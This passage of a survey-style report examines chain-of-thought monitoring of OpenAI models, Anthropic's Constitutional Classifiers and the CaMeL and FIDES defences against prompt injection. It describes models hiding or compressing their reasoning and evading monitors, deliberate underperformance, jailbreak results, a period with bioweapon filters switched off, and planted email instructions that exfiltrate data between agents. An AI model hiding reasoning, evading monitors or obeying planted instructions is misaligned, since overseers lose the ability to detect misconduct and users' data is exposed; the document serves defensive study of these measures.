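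The warning came within six months. The table compares the results for three successive OpenAI models with AISI's September estimates of unwritten reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning, chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
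| Time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was given a trivia question and told to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and it answered correctly. The question needed only recall, so this is weak evidence of hidden reasoning, but the chain of thought would have given a monitor no information about how Astra reached the answer.

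According to 凤凰网, the AISI report found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but had trouble doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure how well models follow an explicit instruction. A model that can hide its reasons when told to may never do so otherwise, and AISI gave no figures on how often models hide their reasons in ordinary use.

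### How much a monitor still sees

OpenAI also tested how well monitors could judge Astra when nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap disappeared on three of the tests.

The loss of evidence persisted on two other tests, one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answers to health questions. In both, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change. Researchers had found the same kind of omission with hints in quiz questions. Making Astra reason for longer would therefore recover much of the lost evidence, but not all of it, and would take more computation.

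AISI found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than before. Outsiders see less of the reasoning because they receive summaries instead of the raw text. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

Recent models evaded monitoring more often than earlier ones when testers told them to, most clearly when the monitor saw only the reasoning or only the actions. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning that it had to write out, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a chain of thought can help with a forbidden plan without revealing it, just as a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read can still use it for train times. The commentary concludes that confidence should already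 have dropped a lot, but I would not go quite that far.

An agent's reasoning leads to actions, and a monitor that also sees those actions may notice what the agent is doing. But as models become able to reason more without writing, fewer of the incriminating steps need to appear in their written reasoning.

Weaker monitoring also makes other safety evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be one, but a model that writes down less that could incriminate it will also tend to receive fewer flags.

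### Why monitoring got harder

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate the reasoning they leave alone from the behaviour they train. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training makes them more capable without written reasoning.

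In November, OpenAI published a study of how such factors affect two stand-ins for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought. Unwritten reasoning improved as base models (models with only pre-training) reached lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers it to 4. Developers pre-train models to predict text better, so they can hardly avoid this effect while making models more capable.

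Some changes to the architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. This supports the critics' view that architecture matters, but doesn't contradict Pachocki's claim that Astra's decline had other causes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the chain of thought.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, in which such training made OLMo much worse at controlling its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both studies at OpenAI, wrote in September that Astra's control had risen during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. Different training tasks may explain the conflict. OLMo practised only mathematics, while a model trained to work with people and tools has more opportunities to adjust what it writes.

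*Astra is hard to monitor* casts doubt on whether greater capability explains the whole decline. Extending the earlier trend would have put Astra's horizon without written reasoning at five to nine minutes, far below AISI's estimate. The commentary suggests recurrent depth, changes in the training data and accidental pressure on the chain of thought as possible causes. A trend drawn through a few models is a poor basis for such a precise prediction, and contamination could account for part of the gap. The cause still matters, because a developer can undo an accident in training or a choice of architecture. If monitoring weakens simply because models improve, developers can preserve it only by finding a countermeasure or slowing down.

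OpenAI calls its two measures "imperfect proxies" but concludes that they point to models becoming harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. Tests of actual monitors point the same way, though they also show that Astra's reasoning is still worth reading.

### Watching actions and reading activations

If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that actions can be far less revealing than reasoning.

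A monitor given only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. The improvement was real on two tests, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. On others, OpenAI traced the higher score to quirks of the test or to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A monitor that was also given the written reasoning still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, so clearer actions and outputs did not make up for the missing reasoning.

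Watching actions works best when the action is plainly wrong, such as deleting a protected file. It helps much less when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model was trying. It also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, including by customers, and describes the amount of computing as significant.

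The other option is to read the activations, where unwritten reasoning takes place. OpenAI already does this with probes, but there is little evidence that probes can replace monitoring of written reasoning. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a forum post, describes AISI research on models that underperform on purpose. Probes trained on examples of deception did well at first, while a monitor given only the models' outward behaviour got worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

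Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals as well as its reasoning. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

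## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering what goes in and comes out

A developer can check what users ask for and what a model answers even if the model writes down little of its reasoning. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and stop it if it turns to forbidden subjects such as chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) presented the first version.

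Constitutional Classifiers mainly targeted the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong, so a single leaked answer would help much less than a universal jailbreak.

### From written rules to a trained filter

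The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary English describing forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted content essential for keeping the classifiers from blocking harmless requests.

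A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover every category on both lists, and answers to them. Another model discards any refusals. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by adding known styles of jailbreak. Anthropic also has a model invent new attacks, and adds a large amount of harmless text. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples.

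Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on this material to serve as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The system can't take back a decision to stop, so a brief false alarm does as much damage as a lasting one. Training gradually takes this into account by scoring each token with

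(1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the classifier reads a harmless answer of five tokens and gives estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The penalty for an estimate p on a harmless answer is −ln(1 − p), which adds up to 2.11 at the start of training. By the end, the last three tokens all count as 0.7, and the penalty is 3.94. The classifier therefore learns to avoid even a momentary spike.

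### The tests of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and each produced some of their best-known results. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six.

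The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and rules about chemical weapons only. They ran automated tests on it, using kinds of jailbreak that they had left out of its training. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary by Anthropic, reports that the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

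The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them. The success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because automated attempts do not adapt to the filter as a determined person would. According to Anthropic's summary, participants in a public contest to break the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attacks with different parts of the system switched on. About 14% succeeded against a model that relied on refusal training alone. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction, at least against these attacks.

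To connect their results with real harm, the researchers modelled building a weapon as a series of steps and gave an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, a figure based on the most successful participant. If a process has ten steps that all need detailed answers, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of information. An attacker who needed help with only one step would have much better odds.

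### The current design

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this system after finding more ways around it. Among other weaknesses, its output classifier saw only the answer, and some answers look harmless unless read alongside the request. The new "exchange" classifier reads both together. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often, but it needed 50% more computation than the old input and output classifiers combined.

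To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first run a linear probe, which reads the main model's activations as it answers. The main model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion weights, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

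Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. If two conversations begin identically but only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout their shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position in the training loss in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the last gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with little penalty.

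When the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier made from a small Claude model gives a second opinion. The system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Positive scores point towards harm and negative ones away from it. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below a threshold of zero, so the answer would continue. For most users, a high probe score therefore leads only to a little extra computation.

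The table compares the stages of this work. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Added computation, relative to the old system | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
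| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier (current design) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest improvement. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of that needed to run the model, which is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

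The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the version of the old system in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the drop is about a third.

The evidence for better protection is encouraging but limited. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts should have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but if weaknesses appeared at random, one or none would turn up about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in some 1,700 hours of attacks on the current design. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, notes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's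 other methods.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the methods that had worked against the old system on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. Both methods would be unreliable for an attacker who can't recognise a wrong answer, though a future method might reduce accuracy less.

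### A hundred harmless requests for each harmful one

Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful and that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, the rate to which Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers using a public collection of conversations. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter would block about 100 harmless ones and, at best, the one harmful one.

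Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% still leaves about 50 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one. If only one request in a million is harmful, the original 0.1% rate would block about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. A company therefore can't treat a single block as evidence that the user is dangerous. If it suspended accounts on that basis, almost everyone it suspended would be innocent.

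Wrongly blocking 100 requests in 100,000 may be acceptable if it stops a weapon, but the false alarms fall more heavily on scientific requests. If 1,000 of the requests concern biology or chemistry and all the false alarms are among them, one in ten harmless scientific requests is blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

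### Dual-use biology

Biology is difficult to filter because legitimate research can closely resemble preparation for an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed work aimed to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

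A filter can block this request and still allow one about a chikungunya treatment, whereas removing virology from the model would have left it unable to help with either. The developer can also grant exceptions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that life scientists can apply to Anthropic for fuller access.

Filters are also quicker to correct. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters blocked almost all biology requests because the company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In tests, this cut blocked biology requests by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. If Anthropic had instead filtered biology out of the training data, allowing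 those questions might have required retraining the main model.

The system passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology, so the user may still get an answer. This makes false alarms less disruptive for users and lets Anthropic keep a wide safety margin.

So far, though, the filter has not distinguished well between professional work and misuse. In August 2026, Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

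### Eleven months without filters

A filter can only block harmful content in traffic that passes through it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* that its biological-weapons filters had not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

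The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic. Reviewers therefore received no alerts, just as they would have if there had been no misuse.

Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors' checks would not have stopped someone seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic said an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

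After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the other 440 came from people whose job was to attack the models. Staff read the remaining 62, and *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that they found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help.

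This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but the automated search apparently looked only at what people wrote, not at the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues had adopted exchange classifiers because harm can be easier to see when a classifier reads both. A careful attacker might also have written requests that Sonnet 5 did not recognise as high risk, so no person would have read them.

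In a commentary, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying implication is that similar gaps likely exist elsewhere. Thezvi also describes a separate incident in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that the person had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak.

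The attacks on Sharma and colleagues' prototype had already exposed a small example. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answer, and a mistake in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens. Thousands of hours of attacks on a classifier are little evidence that it is switched on, so a developer also needs regular tests that send a forbidden request through every route to the model. Such mistakes can't expose dangerous material that a model never learned.

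### Can a filter judge meaning?

Two theoretical papers argue that no filter of this kind can be complete. *LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes semantic censorship, which judges what a text means, from syntactic censorship, which judges its form. It argues that semantic censorship of a model's outputs is impossible if the model is good enough at following instructions, because a user can ask for the same content in endlessly many forms, including some the filter cannot interpret.

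The paper also argues that the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in every case. For example, a model's output may be a computer program, and no general method can determine what every possible program will do.

The impossibility result rules out a guarantee, but a filter can still work well on the requests people actually send, and it can refuse anything it does not understand. Refusing more would inconvenience people with unusual but harmless requests, so the developer has to choose between security and convenience. The result also assumes a model that follows instructions without losing ability. Claude's lower scores on science questions suggest that real models do lose some ability, although better models may lose less.

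*LLM Censorship* also argues that a user can combine several permissible answers into an impermissible one, without disguising any text. Even a perfectly accurate filter would allow each of these answers if it judged every exchange separately.

This is probably the more serious limit in everyday use, because the filter can fail even when it makes no mistakes. A developer can look for patterns across a user's whole history, but the user can spread questions over several accounts or companies. The attacker still needs to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, which should stop many beginners. Removing knowledge from a model has the same problem of recombination.

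### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) examines filters that sit outside a model, have no access to its internal workings and can do less computation than the model. It relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems cannot be solved without a large amount of computation. If interpreting a request takes more computation than the filter can do, the filter cannot distinguish that request from a harmless one, while the model can still interpret and answer it. The paper finds similar barriers to filtering outputs.

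These results concern what can exist, so they don't estimate how often a real filter will fail. A developer could also block any request that the filter cannot interpret, though this would cause more false alarms. But the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic, because companies want safeguards that cost almost nothing to run, and Cunningham and colleagues worked hard to make theirs cheaper. The results suggest that a fixed, cheap filter may become less reliable as the model it guards becomes more capable.

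Anthropic's design no longer fits the assumption that the filter cannot see inside the model. Its probe reads the model's activations, so it can use what the model has already worked out about a request. The proof does not directly cover such a system, but nobody has proved that the probe removes the weakness it identifies. A model could understand a harmful request without producing the patterns that the probe has learned to recognise. The paper concludes more broadly that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. Cunningham and colleagues propose going partway towards combining the two, by letting the classifiers' signals influence how the model chooses its words.

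### When someone else runs the model

As with reasoning monitors, none of this protection is built into the weights. The exchange classifier can stop an answer only because Anthropic's software runs it before passing the text on, and someone who runs the weights elsewhere can use software that doesn't. They could also leave out the probe, even if the developer published it alongside the weights.

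Even refusal training takes some work to undo, but a filter costs nothing to remove.

A rival may not even need the weights. As thezvi explains, a company can train its own model on answers collected from someone else's, and the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The filter still helps a little, because the answers it blocks can't be collected. But the copy can pick up general scientific and programming skill from harmless answers, and its owner decides whether to add a filter.

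## CaMeL: permissions enforced outside the model

An output filter looks for dangerous content, but an email can make an AI assistant act against its user's wishes without containing any. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Bob the budget file. His address is in my last email." The email came from outside the company and contains an instruction to send the file to a stranger. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which aims to keep the file from the stranger even if the email completely fools a model.

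### Why training gives no guarantee

This attack is a prompt injection, and it works because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A database engine handles the two differently, so programmers can stop it from ever running data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, explains that a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote that text. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but the model may still follow instructions in that outside text.

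Training does help. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in what an agent reads while it does tasks in simulated applications, such as a bank or a chat service. The benchmark's standard attack worked only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

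Attackers can also change their wording. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter blocked every standard attack, but 28% of attacks succeeded when Ma and colleagues had another model revise the planted text based on earlier results. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a model trained never to do something will avoid it only with some probability, which depends on the input. In a prompt injection, the attacker can influence that probability because they supply part of the input.

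Developers also cannot simply train agents to ignore every instruction they read, because tool documentation consists of instructions, and a user may want an agent to do everything on a to-do list.

### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides the assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving their contents.

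In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes. For the budget file, the plan might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
file = get_file("budget")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
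```

The privileged model writes these lines before the email is opened, so the planted instruction cannot add a fifth step. But it can still corrupt a value. If the quarantined model followed the instruction and returned the stranger's address as Bob's, the plan would run as written and send the stranger the budget. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the two-model design, and Willison accepts the criticism.

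CaMeL runs the plan in an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value computed from other values inherits their tags.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| email | An outside sender | The user and the sender |
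| address (actually the stranger's) | An outside sender, through the email | The user and the sender |
| file | The user's own drive | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A sensible policy for sending email would require the recipient to come from a trusted source, such as the user's request or address book. This address came from an outside email, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user. A second policy could deny the call outright because the stranger is not allowed to read the file.

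The interpreter does not detect that the address is wrong. If the email had been honest and the quarantined model had returned Bob's real address, that address would have carried the same tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a formal programming language. The message goes to the right person despite a planted instruction, but the address still counts as untrusted because it came from an untrusted email. CaMeL therefore interrupts some harmless tasks too, unless the address matches one the user already trusts.

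### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built at Microsoft. FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and restricts where data with each label may go. Each label in FIDES records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if Ana, Bob and Carl may read the budget, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read a sales report, only Bob and Carl may receive a summary of both.

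FIDES plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted text, the system hides the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can send questions about the contents to a quarantined model or open the variable itself. If it opens the variable, the system treats all its later decisions as untrusted, and the policy blocks them from triggering consequential actions such as sending a file. The planted line may still lead the planner to request an email to the stranger, but the system will not send it.

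This flexibility helps when the next step depends on what an email contains. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if an email proposes a meeting. The planner can have the quarantined model return only a yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer. An attacker could cause a false yes, but a single bit can't hold an instruction or an address.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The table shows the number of successful attacks and, in separate runs without attacks, the percentage of tasks completed in each of the four simulated settings. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The basic planner reads everything directly.

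| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner, policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the basic planner. Hiding text in variables preserves some of the agent's usefulness under those checks. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, which hides text this way, completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with the same checks. Averaged over the four settings, however, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent.

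Some of this loss comes from the model's mistakes with variables, and a better model makes fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The rest is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. In an independent test of ten defences, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

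Ma and colleagues left out the workspace setting, where CaMeL's drawbacks would probably have been smaller. Costa and colleagues found that the planner needs to see what a tool returned before choosing its next step in only 5% of workspace tasks, compared with more than 40% in banking and Slack. Rewording the planted text defeated PIGuard, but it should not help against CaMeL as long as the policies are right, because the interpreter checks where a value came from, regardless of its wording.

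In both designs, the checks are ordinary code and need little computing power, but the extra model calls need more. Tallam and Miller say that using two models roughly doubles the number of calls, and that the delay can exceed ten seconds if the quarantined model processes ten emails. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge extra delay and token use, but did not measure either. A company can save money by using a smaller quarantined model, since finding an address is easier than writing a plan. Willison adds that the smaller model could run on the user's own machine, so the company that provides the planning model would never see the private emails.

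### What the designs guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent can make only the tool calls in its plan, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. Second, a tool call does not run if its arguments break a policy.

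If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the agent cannot send the budget to an address taken from the email unless the user approves. This holds whether the quarantined model detects the deception, is fooled by it or is itself malicious. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof for a small example in which an agent handles private notes and a public email. The proof shows that CaMeL-style tags block every forbidden message, however the quarantined model behaves.

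According to the same work, an attacker may learn something about the notes from the arguments of refused requests, if those are visible. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe. Developers therefore have to be careful with error messages and logs as well as the emails an agent sends.

An agent can also leak information through its pattern of actions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a plan that fetches a web page as many times as some secret number. No policy forbids any single visit, but the page's owner can learn the number by counting them. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks and guarantee only that secret data does not flow directly into a place where outsiders can read it. To prevent these leaks too, they would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret, which would make the agent nearly useless.

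### What they leave open

The quarantined model can still write false or harmful text. A planted instruction could make it return an empty summary of the user's emails, and the plan would deliver it as intended. Tallam and Miller warn that an instruction hidden in a document may also end up in the summary and persuade the user to forward a file by hand.

The policy can fail if the labels are wrong. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks by design. The zero in the table is good evidence that the enforcement works, but little evidence of how well a company would label its own data. If a stranger's address were in a trusted address book, the policy would allow the budget to be sent to the stranger. Some systems might relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector has cleared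 it, and the guarantee would then be no better than the detector.

An agent can still cause harm through actions it has permission to take. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES sometimes changed the password because a payment was large, without reading its description. This broke no policy, since the amount was trusted data and the user had asked for the change. Similarly, an assistant with permission to send Bob files can send him the wrong one. CaMeL also trusts the user, so it does little to stop a user who wants to cause harm.

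CaMeL can fail when one protected agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which never reached the planner of the coordinating agent or the database agent. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated that request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

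The researchers' solution sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the second planner never reads the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The 0.2% offers limited reassurance because an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the handover, as the researchers did.

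### Who writes the policies?

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. A large organisation may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules. CaMeL can ask the user when a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, but people who see too many requests for approval start to click "yes" without reading them. Willison, after two decades in application security, is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about policies.

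Tallam and Miller suggest rules that many tools can share, and checks that depend on the stakes. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file to a shared folder might need a quick confirmation, and sending money or email would need full checks and strong approval. This should reduce interruptions, but their evidence comes from conventional access control, not from tests with CaMeL. The budget example would also change little, since email is in the strictest group.

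Nikolaou and colleagues offer a more direct remedy for some interruptions. Their system translates the plan into a simplified model of everything the plan could do and checks that model against the rules before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the steps that break it, and the planner can try again. In the budget example, the checker could reject a plan that takes the recipient from an email, and the planner might then look Bob up in the address book. Because the model is simplified, the checker sometimes rejects safe plans. CaMeL must still check anything that depends on values known only when the plan runs.

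Christodorescu and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that the permissions an agent needs change with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. But if a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project, the agent needs to open that page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. Software could work out the permissions from each request, but requests are often vague, and by the second one the agent may already have read untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem and want policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's overall powers.

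Even with perfect policies, agents would be unable to do some tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs deliberately keep agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". These designs rule out requests such as dealing with whatever is in a user's inbox. Such requests are also the most dangerous. When Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, 87.5% of attacks succeeded on tasks that left the choice of action to outside text, compared with at most 63.9% on more specific tasks.

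### Agents that operate a screen

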